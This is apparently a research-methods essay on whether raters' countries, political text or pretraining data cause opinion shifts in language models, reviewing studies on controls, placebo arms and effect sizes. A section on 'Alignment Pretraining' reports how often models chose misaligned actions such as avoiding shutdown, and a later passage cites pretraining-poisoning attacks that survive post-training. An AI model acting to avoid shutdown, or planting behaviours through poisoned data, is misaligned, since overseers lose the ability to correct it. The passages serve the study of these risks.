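Models trained on ratings from two countries could end up with different opinions even if people in both countries would have rated every reply identically, because the two sets of ratings can cover different topics and replies. For example, Chileans might ask a chatbot about pensions and abortion while Canadians ask about housing and health care, with each group rating the replies it gets. If both groups rate the same replies to the same prompts, only the ratings can differ. This comparison resembles the label reversal by Bhatia and colleagues, except that the raters determine how many labels differ.

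Collecting different items from each group is still the right design for a developer considering moving its data collection from Canada to Chile, because the prompts would change along with the raters. To measure how much of the effect comes from the raters, the developer could also have people in each country rate the other country's conversations. The experiment would then have four arms, one for each combination of prompts and raters.

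Even when Chilean and Canadian raters judge identical items, the experiment measures the effect of switching from one group of raters to the other, which may not be due to nationality alone. The groups may also differ in age, education and experience with chatbots, and a researcher can match them on only some of these.

### Ratings from different groups of Americans and Germans

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came close to the same-items design. The researchers had Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a small chatbot without safety filtering, answer prompts about gender, sometimes telling it to answer as, for example, a Republican voter or an empathetic person. They selected 1,761 answers and translated them into German. Then 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers for toxicity,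 emotional awareness and three other qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings.

The researchers used DPO to train separate models on the ratings of different groups, with the same number of ratings on each side of a comparison. They did this with seven starting models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Arms compared | Quality rated and tested | Difference between arms | People in the smaller group |
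|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 | 510 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 208 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 138 |

All three differences are statistically significant but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. There was no significant spillover between the two qualities. For example, training on women's rather than men's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness. But with main effects this small, a modest spillover would be hard to detect.

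Toxicity and emotional awareness are not political opinions, so a model can learn to write with more empathy and still take the same position on abortion. Since the chatbot wrote some of the rated answers from a Republican perspective, liberal and conservative raters may also have passed their political preferences on to the models. Giving the trained models a political survey would be an easy way to test this.

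The arms also contain partly different answers, because each participant saw only five from the shared pool. Black participants supplied about 690 ratings. If the researchers drew an equal number of White participants' ratings at random, only about a third of the answers in one arm would also appear in the other. Random assignment prevents this from systematically favouring one group, but the arms still differ by chance. All seven models learned from the same ratings, so their agreement doesn't show that new raters and a new draw of answers would give the same result. Researchers could measure this chance variation by repeatedly splitting the participants into two random groups and training a model on each.

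The direction of the effects on emotional awareness is hard to interpret. Conservative and Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, yet the models trained on conservative and Black participants' ratings scored lower. Higher ratings alone should not cause this, because adding a point to every rating does not change which answer in a pair is better. The groups may have ranked the answers differently. They may also define emotional awareness differently, and the scores, which came from GPT-4o-mini, may fit the liberal and White participants' definition better. The researchers checked these scores against those of two experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but they did not check them against each group's own ratings.

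In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 crowdworkers whether a moderator would be unfair to delete one of two similar comments and keep the other. At least ten people rated each of the 1,500 pairs. The researchers trained classifiers on different groups' judgments and tested them on several groups. The classifier trained on a group's own judgments was usually not the best at predicting them. Some groups, such as people aged 38 and over, were easier to predict whichever group had supplied the training data. A model trained on conservatives' ratings therefore does not necessarily represent conservatives better than other models do.

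The way researchers combine ratings can matter more than who gave them. Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity by 0.242 when they kept every rating, but by 0.158 when they took a majority vote on each answer. Part of this gap may come from the amount of data, since a majority vote leaves one label per answer instead of about three. Experiments that compare groups should combine ratings the same way in every arm.

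Ali and colleagues had raters in Germany and the United States but did not train separate models on each country's ratings. Participants' country had no significant effect on their ratings of any of the five qualities. This result is weak evidence about Western skew, because both countries are Western and all the answers were about gender.

### Preferences from several countries

If a preference dataset records each rater's country, researchers can train a separate model on each country's ratings. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the source of the questions that Bhatia and colleagues used, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, who had 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt and rated replies from up to four models (*PRISM-X*, 2026), so the countries differ in their prompts and replies as well as their raters. PRISM also has few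 participants from outside the United Kingdom and the United States. *PLURAL* (2026), which trains a separate adapter for each country, leaves PRISM out because it has too few people per country.

Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used the PRISM dataset to train reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom because they took them to represent majority opinion. Their method starts from a general reward model and keeps mainly the response pairs on which that model disagrees with the country's raters. It then gives less weight to the pairs with the strongest disagreement, which may reflect mistakes or extreme views.

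For four of the countries, they compared the reward for each possible answer to international survey questions with the share of people in that country who chose it. A score of 100 means a perfect match.

| Reward model | Chile | Australia | Mexico | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the country's preferences | 83.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 | 82.9 |
| After training | 92.6 | 81.8 | 92.5 | 91.9 |

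Gains of about nine points may not come from raters passing on their country's opinions. Chile, Mexico and Canada all end at nearly the same score, which suggests a common cause, such as rewards that became more even across the options. The researchers also chose these four countries partly because their method had predicted PRISM preferences best there.

To rule out a common cause, an experimenter can score each model against the other country's answers too. Let A_jk be the agreement between a model trained on country j's data and the survey answers of country k:

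$$\text{country-specific effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{11}-A_{21}) + (A_{22}-A_{12})\big]$$

This effect is zero if training brings both models nine points closer to both countries, and nine points if it brings each model nine points closer to its own country only.

Even a clear country-specific effect in the reward models would not show that chat models trained with them acquire it. Ryan and colleagues found that the chat model Starling's ranking of countries hardly resembled its reward model's. Oh and colleagues did not train chat models, so they did not test this. They also report that the preferences their method emphasises often concern tone, style or depth of explanation, which fits the earlier finding that most preference pairs differ little in values.

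*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset in which the median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. The prompts are in English, Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi. The candidate replies were sampled in a way that makes them differ more than usual, so raters have a better chance to express different preferences.

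*PLURAL* uses Community Alignment as a baseline, with one set of 53,988 rows from Indian participants and another of 32,648 from Brazilians. It keeps only conversations that participants began with their own prompts about something that represents their values. This makes the data more relevant to opinions, but Indians and Brazilians therefore rated different items. Differences between the Indian and Brazilian models could come from the prompts, the languages or the amount of data as well as the raters. *PLURAL*'s own data led to better results than Community Alignment with fewer rows, about a third as many for India and just over half as many for Brazil, so how researchers collect a country's preferences also matters.

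### Survey answers from Germany and Mexico

Training on survey answers avoids differences in the prompts, because people in every country answer the same questions. Da Silva and colleagues did this for Germany and Mexico with a method called CultureLLM, which pairs World Values Survey questions and paraphrases of them with answers based on the country's overall survey results. The researchers rebuilt the Mexican data because CultureLLM had pooled Mexico with Argentina.

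They used LoRA to train a German and a Mexican version of each of six models, with roughly 2 to 31 billion parameters, from the Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL, Llama 3.2 and Muse Glimmer families. In the role of different kinds of people, the models then answered four other survey questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people.

The Mexican versions moved slightly closer to the average Mexican answers, but the German versions moved away from the average German answers, by 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the models wrote out their answers. The results also varied between models. On happiness, agreement with the German average hardly changed for the German version of the largest Gemma model but fell by 0.164 for the German version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

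Training on either country's answers might have moved a model toward Mexican opinion and away from German opinion. Scoring both versions on both countries' answers, as in the formula above, would separate that shared shift from the effect of each country's data. Poor generalisation could also explain the result, since none of the four test questions appeared in the training data. Liu and colleagues also found weaker shifts on questions their models had not been trained on.

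Training also made the models worse at reproducing how much groups within a country differ. On a scale where 1 means the right amount of variation, the median score fell from 0.754 to 0.496 for Germany and from 0.616 to 0.421 for Mexico. This may be because the training answers represent each country as a whole and contain no information about how, for example, young and old Mexicans differ. Methods that train on the full distribution of answers might do better. In a less controlled comparison on one small model, a version trained that way reproduced both the amount and the pattern of variation better than the CultureLLM versions did.

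### Reddit posts from national and political groups

OpinionGPT is a set of LoRA adapters for Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft. Its creators trained each adapter on posts from a Reddit forum where members of one group answer questions, such as r/AskAGerman. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) evaluated ten of the adapters. Four represent Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people in the Middle East, two represent liberals and conservatives, and the other four represent gender or age groups. They asked each version of the model 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times and compared the answers with those of the matching group. They also tested Phi-3 without an adapter, both with and without an instruction to answer as a member of the group.

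Every adapter brought Phi-3 closer to its group's answer distributions, and for eight of the ten groups it did so more than the instruction did. But Phi-3's answers originally varied less than people's, and the adapters made them more varied, often more varied than the real group's. Some of the improvement could come from this added variation alone rather than from anything specific to the group. Training an adapter on an unrelated forum, such as one about cooking, would show how much of the improvement any Reddit text can produce.

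Williams and colleagues also tested whether the adapters reproduce the correlations between people's opinions. For example, if groups that value family more also respect authority more, the average answers to those two questions will correlate across groups. The researchers calculated this correlation for every pair of suitable questions, once for people and once for the ten adapters, and compared the two sets. A score of 1 means that the pattern is the same, and random answers score about 0.

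| Source of the answers | Individual questions | Questions grouped by topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT adapters | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Phi-3 told which group to represent | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| One random half of respondents compared with the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The adapters came closer to each group's answers to individual questions but reproduced almost none of the pattern across groups. The researchers suggest that separately trained adapters may diverge, whereas a single model given ten instructions uses the same weights for all of them. Chance variation between training runs would have this effect, since any difference between two adapters counts as a difference between their groups. Training each adapter with several seeds and averaging the results would show how much of the pattern this variation has hidden.

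The adapters are limited evidence about nationality because the forums cover different questions, a weakness of any different-items design. Reddit users are also younger than the general population. People post in these forums mainly in English, so the German adapter represents Germans who choose to explain their country in English.

### Testing whether the raters' country matters

These experiments show that changing the raters can change a model's tone, and that training on data from a country or group can change the model's survey answers. None of them had raters in Western and non-Western countries rate the same answers, trained a model on each country's ratings, and measured the models' opinions, so the idea that Western raters gave existing models a Western skew remains untested.

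Even small differences between raters could matter. Suppose 55% of raters in India and 45% in the United States prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model finds both equally likely. By the formula for DPO's end point, with β at 0.1, the model trained on Indian ratings would choose A 88% of the time and the one trained on American ratings 12%. However, if the two groups agree on nearly every pair, their training data will be almost identical, and so will the models.

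Community Alignment could provide a starting point for the test because at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. Community Alignment describes this overlap as a first for a preference dataset. The test would need prompts that people in two or more countries had rated in the same language, with replies that express different values. An experimenter could also translate one set of replies and recruit new raters, as Ali and colleagues did for Germany.

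With ten raters per country, the standard error of the share who prefer one reply is about 16 points. A real difference of 10 points on a single pair of replies would be hard to detect, and a model might learn preferences peculiar to those raters. The experiment would therefore need many pairs on each issue. It should also train models on ratings from separate samples of people in the same country, because a gap between the models trained on Indian and American ratings means little unless it is larger than the gap between models trained on two groups of Americans.

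## Testing whether the opinions in the data caused the shift

Almost any fine-tuning can change a model's answers to political questions, even fine-tuning on film reviews or maths problems. So if a model answers differently after training on one party's opinions or one country's preferences, the opinions may not be the cause. To find out, the experimenter has to train other copies of the model on data that lack the opinions but are otherwise as similar as possible.

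In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight datasets each. Four datasets contained political text, including news articles and political questions with answers. The other four were neutral: film reviews, general conversations, maths problems and summaries of scientific papers. They gave every model the Political Compass Test with ten prompts and eight text-generation settings, which produced 2,693 complete tests.

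With four models, four datasets of each kind and two axes, there were 32 possible shifts for each kind of data. The neutral data produced a significant shift in 26 cases and the political data in 24. Summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's economic score by 4.3 points, while summaries of political news moved it by 2.4 points in the same direction.

Kamal and colleagues conclude that the political content of the data makes no difference. The counts don't establish that, because two datasets can both shift a score significantly but by different amounts or in opposite directions. For example, film reviews moved Gemma's social score by 0.35 points, and political news articles moved it by 2.0 points in the opposite direction.

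The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence, because the researchers trained one copy per model and dataset, then treated repeated tests of that copy as separate observations. Changing the settings for generating text mostly had little effect, so the 80 or so tests of each copy provide little more information than ten would. The researchers trained three copies with different seeds on one dataset, but they compared the quality of the copies' summaries, not their political scores.

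The models trained on neutral datasets are *placebo arms*. A placebo arm gets the same training as the opinion arm, but its data express no opinion on the questions later asked. The gap between the two arms still includes the effect of every other difference between their datasets. For example, a placebo arm trained on maths problems can get the same amount of training as the opinion arm, but its data won't match the style of a political argument.

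### Data without political opinions

Three small experiments tested whether apparently apolitical data can change political answers. None of them seems to have gone through peer review.

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name a favourite sports team. One copy learned from 98 examples naming teams in coastal US states, and the other from 99 naming teams in the South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative. He had chosen nine test questions in advance, with answers from 0 to 9, such as how much the model supports abortion.

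Before training, the model put at least 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Afterwards, both copies spread their probability more widely, and the centre of the distribution moved by several points on some questions. But the two copies changed in much the same way. Both became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one.

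The choice of region can't explain a change that both copies share, but the format of the data might. Every example contained the same question, and nearly every answer was different, so the model did best by spreading its probability over many answers. It may have done the same with the ratings.

The second experiment changed a text's style but not its subject. A researcher took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o-mini reword them to sound like Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini also rated nearly all of the reworded excerpts politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. After fine-tuning on the reworded excerpts, GPT-4.1 scored significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass Test. An equal mix of reworded and original excerpts had a smaller effect.

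The slant ratings ran from left to right, but the model moved on the libertarian–authoritarian axis. The rewording may have added insults or appeals to strength that a left–right rating would miss. The researcher gave each model the test ten times, which doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

In the third experiment, the researchers tested whether raters' opinions pass to models through neutral conversations, and found no reliable evidence that they do. They used PRISM conversations in which participants had not been told to discuss values or controversial subjects. They built about 600 preference pairs per country from raters in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, and used DPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each country's pairs. They then compared each copy's answers to international survey questions with those of people in all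 four countries. Every similarity score was between 0.70 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The American and British copies were about 0.02 closer to their own country than to the average of the other three. The Mexican copy was 0.016 further from its own country, and the Chilean copy 0.033 further. All four intervals included zero. This pattern could also arise without any influence from the raters, because all four copies matched American and British opinion at about 0.74 and Chilean and Mexican opinion at roughly 0.71. If four identical models had those scores, the American and British ones would be 0.02 closer to their own country and the Chilean and Mexican ones 0.02 further.

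The null result is weak evidence because the model and the datasets were very small. PRISM also contains conversations about controversial subjects. Training on 600 pairs from those would show whether the experiment could have detected a transfer of opinions.

Apolitical data can have a clear partisan effect when they suggest a particular kind of person. In the workshop paper *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 100 questions about music. One version expressed the tastes of a conservative, working-class American who likes country music, and the other expressed those of a progressive who likes pop, indie and hip-hop. On OpinionQA, the original model was 0.047 closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Training on the progressive's tastes widened this gap to 0.076, while training on the conservative's tastes left the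 model 0.058 closer to Republicans. Perhaps a list of teams contains too little information about the person who supports them.

### Four other explanations and their controls

When a model's answers shift after training on political data, at least four explanations compete with the opinions themselves.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned to state opinions at all | Placebo arm with opinions on unrelated subjects | The placebo arm shifts as much as the political one |
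| It has picked up a style and the views that go with it | Style-matched arm without the opinions | The style-matched arm shifts as much as the political one |
| It agrees more | Reversed items | Agreement rises for a statement and for its opposite |
| It has become less coherent | Capability test | Scores fall, or answers stop making sense |

**Stating opinions.** Terry suggests that his results may reflect Qwen learning to state opinions. Before training, Qwen typically began explaining its ratings by denying that it had personal opinions, whereas every training example stated a preference without hesitation. A model that stops hedging may reveal a leaning it already had. Maths problems would not control for this, because they don't teach a model to state preferences. Terry's sports answers would be a better placebo if the experiment's political answers were equally short and direct. Counting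 neutral answers and refusals separately also helps to detect whether a model has stopped hedging.

The main experiment by Graham and colleagues tested for an effect of style. They wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions in dry academic prose, then reworded all three sets in ChatGPT's usual conversational tone. A GPT-4.1 judge scored the trained models' answers on ten other topics, such as criminal justice and health, from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table gives the average change in score from the original GPT-4.1.

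| Style of the training answers | Right-leaning | Balanced | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Conversational | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.16 |

The balanced academic answers also moved the model to the right. Measured relative to that arm, the right-leaning answers had an effect of −0.15 instead of −0.20, and the left-leaning answers had an effect of +0.25 instead of +0.19 (calculated from unrounded averages). The balanced answers had almost no effect when written in a conversational style, so the academic tone may have caused much of their shift. Tone alone can't explain the gap between the right-leaning and left-leaning arms, because the gap was still large in the conversational style, though about a quarter smaller.

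Tone had a much stronger effect in the same researchers' experiment on food safety. They trained one model on accurate, plainly worded answers and another on the same information written in the voice of a wellness magazine. They scored the models from 0 to 1 on how firmly they pushed back when users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. The original model scored 0.74, the one trained on the plain answers 0.82, and the one trained on the wellness version 0.58.

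An AI judge can also mistake style for opinion. The researchers included 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills as a negative control, since the training should not affect opinions on these topics. The economics models' political scores barely changed on these questions. But when the judge rated the wellness model's answers to them on a scale from scientific to credulous, the score rose by 0.27, perhaps because of tone alone. Forced-choice questions don't need a judge. On 159 such questions, the academic economics models chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time after right-leaning training, 60% after balanced training and 84% after left-leaning training.

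The authoritarian shift after training on Trump-style text could partly reflect a tendency to agree with statements, because agreeing raises the test's authoritarian score. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". Researchers therefore can't assume which answer a model favours, and need to test each arm of the experiment with both statements and their opposites. The wording should be plain, because, as *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, "yes" is an ambiguous answer to a question that begins "don't you agree".

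The left- and right-leaning academic economics models both scored 0.82 for pushing back on users' delusions, slightly above the original model. But a model trained on right-leaning answers to practical business questions scored only 0.51, so a result from one arm doesn't carry over to another.

Terry asked his models to explain some of their most unusual ratings. One explanation for rating abortion a 9 was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The coastal model was incoherent more often than the Southern one, so even the differences between the two may not reflect opinions.

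Less certain answers can look like a change of opinion. The original Qwen usually rated its support for gay marriage at 9 on a scale from 0 to 9, so any added uncertainty lowers the average. If training spread 30% of the probability evenly over the whole scale, the average would fall from 9 to 7.65, and the model would look more conservative.

Graham and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The economics models stayed within one percentage point of the original model's score of 94.6%, while a model trained on false claims about food safety fell to 78.4%. A maths test can miss faults that appear only in answers about opinions, so the experimenter should also read a sample of explanations from each arm.

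### Which two arms to add first

Suppose an experimenter has a starting model and one arm trained on political opinions, and can afford two more arms.

1. Run reversed items and a capability test on both existing models. These need no further training, and may already explain the shift.
2. Add an arm with the opposite opinions on the same questions, in the same style. For preference data, reversing the labels does this. For news, it takes corpora matched on topic, or rewritten articles. Comparing the two arms cancels the effects they share, including any new readiness to state opinions.
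3. Add an arm that covers the same questions in the same style without taking a side. It works as both a placebo and a style-matched arm, and shows how far each set of opinions moved the model. It does not teach the model to state opinions, so a shift in the same direction in both opinion arms but not in this one points to that explanation.
4. Train several copies per arm, and compare the arms with one another as well as with the starting model.

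The claim that the opinions in the data caused the shift fails if the two opposing arms end up with the same opinions, as the sports models roughly did. It fails for one side if the neutral arm moves at least as far in that side's direction as the arm trained on that side's opinions.

Graham and colleagues repeated the economics experiment on Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, and the result comes close to this second pattern. According to the AI judge, the left-leaning answers moved Gemma 0.087 to the left, so the opinions still seem to matter. But the right-leaning answers moved it only 0.039 to the right, less than the 0.060 from the balanced answers, so this measure gives no evidence that the right-leaning opinions pushed the model to the right. The forced-choice questions do give such evidence, because Gemma chose the left-leaning option 39% of the time before training, 32% after the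 balanced answers and 21% after the right-leaning ones. The researchers trained each of these arms with only one seed.

A small difference between arms refutes the claim that the opinions caused the shift only if the experiment could have detected a larger one. With five runs per arm and the standard deviation of 5 points assumed earlier, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 7 points on either side of the estimate. Finding no difference between the opinion arm and the neutral arm would therefore rule out an effect of 10 points, but not one of 5.

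## Reasoning from the experiment to the skew of an existing model

Suppose further training on posts from a left-wing forum raises a model's support for rent control by 15 points more than a matched control does. A widely used chatbot also supports rent control. The experiment shows that such posts can produce this opinion, but not that they produced it in the chatbot. The chatbot's developer may have left the forum out of its training data, or the opinion may come from the example answers used in SFT.

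To find out whether the posts explain the chatbot's opinion, a researcher would have to estimate a different target effect:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(C, P)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(C', P)]$$

Here C is the developer's whole pretraining corpus, C′ is the same corpus with the posts replaced by other text, and P is the developer's post-training. If this difference is close to zero, the posts don't explain the chatbot's opinion, however strongly they shift a model trained on them last.

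### Text that makes a base model more toxic and a tuned model less toxic

The two effects can even have opposite signs. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on cleaned web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained each version twice with different seeds. They scored the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100, before and after ordinary post-training.

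| Stage | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts | Effect of the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 | +8.1 |
| After SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | −1.7 |
| After DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | −11.4 |

The 4chan posts clearly make a base model more toxic. But after DPO, the model trained with 10% 4chan posts has a toxicity score of 27.5, and it would have scored 38.9 without them. If a developer had released this DPO version, it would have been wrong to blame the posts for its remaining toxicity.

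The reversal comes from an interaction between pretraining and preference data. DPO lowered toxicity by 2.5 points in the model trained without 4chan posts and by 22 points in the model trained with them. Toxic text was also easier to detect from the internal activity of a model trained with the posts, so perhaps DPO had a clearer feature to suppress. The models with 4chan posts also trained on more text, because the amount of clean text stayed the same. Still, the posts lowered toxicity after DPO at every proportion from 5% to 20%.

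Partisan text might have the same effect. A model trained on a lot of it could be better at recognising slant, and so easier to tune toward neutrality. This is a guess, because the 4chan experiment measured only toxicity, but it is a reason not to infer a chat model's skew from how some text affects a base model.

### Changing part of the corpus during pretraining

A stronger design changes part of the corpus during pretraining, then gives every arm the same post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used it in *Alignment Pretraining* to study how text about AI systems affects a model's behaviour in the role of an AI assistant. Each of their questions describes a situation and offers two actions, including one they call misaligned, which would help an AI pursue its own goals, for example by avoiding shutdown. The experiment therefore concerns how models predict an AI will behave,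 not their political opinions.

The researchers compared four base models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action. For the "matched" questions, the added documents described AIs in similar situations. The researchers wrote no documents for the "unmatched" questions.

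| Arm | Change to the corpus | Matched questions | Unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | Other web text replaces most text about AI, about 9% of the corpus | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment | About 1% added documents in which AIs misbehave | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment | About 1% added documents in which AIs behave well | 9% | 6% |

The filtered arm comes closest to explaining an existing tendency, because it removes text that was already in an ordinary corpus. Removing that text lowered the rate by 14 points on the matched questions. The alignment arm had a much larger effect, but it added text that language models wrote for the experiment. It shows what a developer could achieve by adding such text, but doesn't explain why the unfiltered model behaves as it does.

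The rise from 45% to 51% in the misalignment arm is harder to interpret because a model choosing at random would score 50%. The added documents may have made this model less decisive rather than giving it a preference for misbehaviour.

All four models then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the alignment model 9%, so a 25-point gap remained after post-training. The misalignment model, however, now chose it less often than the unfiltered one. As with the 4chan posts, the same text had opposite effects on the base model and the tuned model.

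Tice and colleagues trained only one model per arm because each run took about 20,000 hours of H100 GPU time. Chance probably doesn't explain a 25-point gap, but it could explain some of the smaller ones. The unfiltered arm also reuses a model from earlier work, which was trained on its data in a different order.

Political text may have weaker effects than documents about AI assistants. Those documents describe the role the model is asked to play, whereas a newspaper column on immigration expresses its author's opinion. A model could learn what the columnist thinks without giving the same opinion in its own answers.

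### How much each gap matters

Waight and colleagues call their continued pretraining on Chinese news an "imperfect approximation" of changing a model's original data. One reason is that later examples probably influence the weights more, since training on new text partly overwrites what the model learned earlier.

Tice and colleagues tested the effect of timing by adding their documents only near the end. In one version, the documents appeared in the last 50 billion tokens, and in another, they appeared in an extra billion tokens of continued pretraining, half of which were ordinary text. The late documents changed the base models more than documents spread throughout pretraining did, although there were only about a tenth as many of them.

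After post-training, adding the alignment documents only in continued pretraining gave nearly the same rate of misaligned choices as including them throughout (15.2% and 13.2%). Timing changed the effect of the misalignment documents more. Spreading them throughout pretraining left the post-trained model less misaligned than the unfiltered one, but adding them late could increase misalignment in a way that survived post-training. An experimenter who used only continued pretraining could therefore get the direction of these documents' effect wrong.

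In one arm of the Chinese experiment, all the new text was state-scripted articles, but matching documents make up only 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The experiment therefore greatly overstates their share. It also understates their number, because CulturaX has about 48 times as many matching documents as the experiment had training examples. That is also about 41 times as many documents as CulturaX has from Chinese Wikipedia. Their share probably matters more when other documents contradict them, and their number probably matters more when few do.

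A small share of the pretraining data can have a lasting effect. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025), three of four kinds of attack still had measurable effects after post-training when the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. But attackers choose their text to plant a particular behaviour, and ordinary web pages contain little that would counteract it. The 1% in *Alignment Pretraining* was also unusually concentrated, since each of the two arms had about 2,800 documents for every matched question. Right-leaning documents make up a similar or slightly larger share of real corpora, but they are spread over every political issue.

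An experimenter can narrow this gap by mixing the text of interest into ordinary text at several proportions, such as 1%, 10% and 100%. If the effect has almost disappeared at 10%, the result at 100% is weak evidence of the text's effect in a real corpus.

There is little direct evidence on whether LoRA shifts a model's opinions differently from full training. Waight and colleagues found that a lower rank changed little, and Liu and colleagues found more amplification on average when they trained all the weights of a small model. These results don't suggest that LoRA creates shifts that full training would not, but neither study compared the two methods on a large body of news. The comparison matters because a developer's pretraining changes every weight. Training one pair of experimental arms with both methods would test for a difference and take little compute.

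Small models may respond to data differently from large ones. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that one way of ordering the training text raised scores on a grammar test by about 9 points on average in models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The gains were largest in the smallest models, and the largest model did not benefit. In the Grokipedia experiment, changing the encyclopedia shifted the 8-billion-parameter model by about 14 points and the 32-billion-parameter model by 8.5.

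Those results suggest that experiments on small models exaggerate effects, but Tice and colleagues cite work in which pretraining influenced later behaviour more as model size and the amount of data grew. The direction of the error is therefore unknown, so repeating an experiment at two or three model sizes is more informative than correcting its result based on one of these findings.

**Length of post-training.** Waight and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 6,706 instructions. Tice and colleagues used about 320 times as many conversations, followed by DPO. The effect of their alignment documents fell from 36 points in the base models to 25 in the tuned ones, though the two figures come from slightly different prompts. This is better evidence than Waight and colleagues' result that effects of pretraining can survive a developer's post-training.

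The experiment may still overstate how much of an opinion learned in pretraining would survive in a commercial model. The safety examples in its post-training data mostly concerned dangerous or abusive requests, not the situations in the test. The post-training also left out the long reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. A developer who tunes a model directly on political questions could remove much more of a pretrained opinion.

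### Models trained from scratch on political or historical text

Pretraining experiments that vary political or cultural text are hard to find. The closest cases are models trained only on old documents. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two Polish models, with 107 and 349 million parameters, trained on text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the larger one invented contradictory population figures. Given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group.

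The models evidently learned the period's prejudices from their training text, since they had no other source. But the evidence is only a few samples, and the hostile ones followed a prompt that named the subject. The experiment also had no second arm trained on different text from the same period, so the samples can't show which newspapers or books the prejudices came from.

Larger historical models would be better suited to an experiment. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters, and compares it with other models whose training text ends between 1875 and 1930. Some of these have versions tuned to follow instructions, so a researcher could give them survey questions. The researcher would need to choose the tuning instructions carefully. On text from before 1914, TypewriterLM's prediction error was 1.24 bits per byte before tuning, 1.23 after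 tuning on one instruction set, and 1.96 after tuning on another, which suggests that the second set moved the model a long way from the language of its period.

A researcher could turn such a model into an experiment on political text by training one copy on a period's conservative newspapers and another on its socialist ones, with the same books and official records in both. The models would be small enough to train several times, and they would have no prior opinions from modern web text.

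### What audits of training data add

An audit can show whether a suspected source is present in an existing model's data, without the need to train a new model. For example, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl. Many developers take their text from this web archive, but finding the pages there doesn't show that they changed any model, particularly since developers filter the archive before using it.

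*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Russian state propaganda from a model's pretraining data. It also notes that Russian law suppresses opposing views, so ordinary Russian web pages lean toward the state's position on some subjects. Filtering can't restore what censorship kept people from writing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding text with the desired behaviour had a much larger effect than removing text without it. Training a copy of the model on the unfiltered Russian text would show how much the filter changes its answers.

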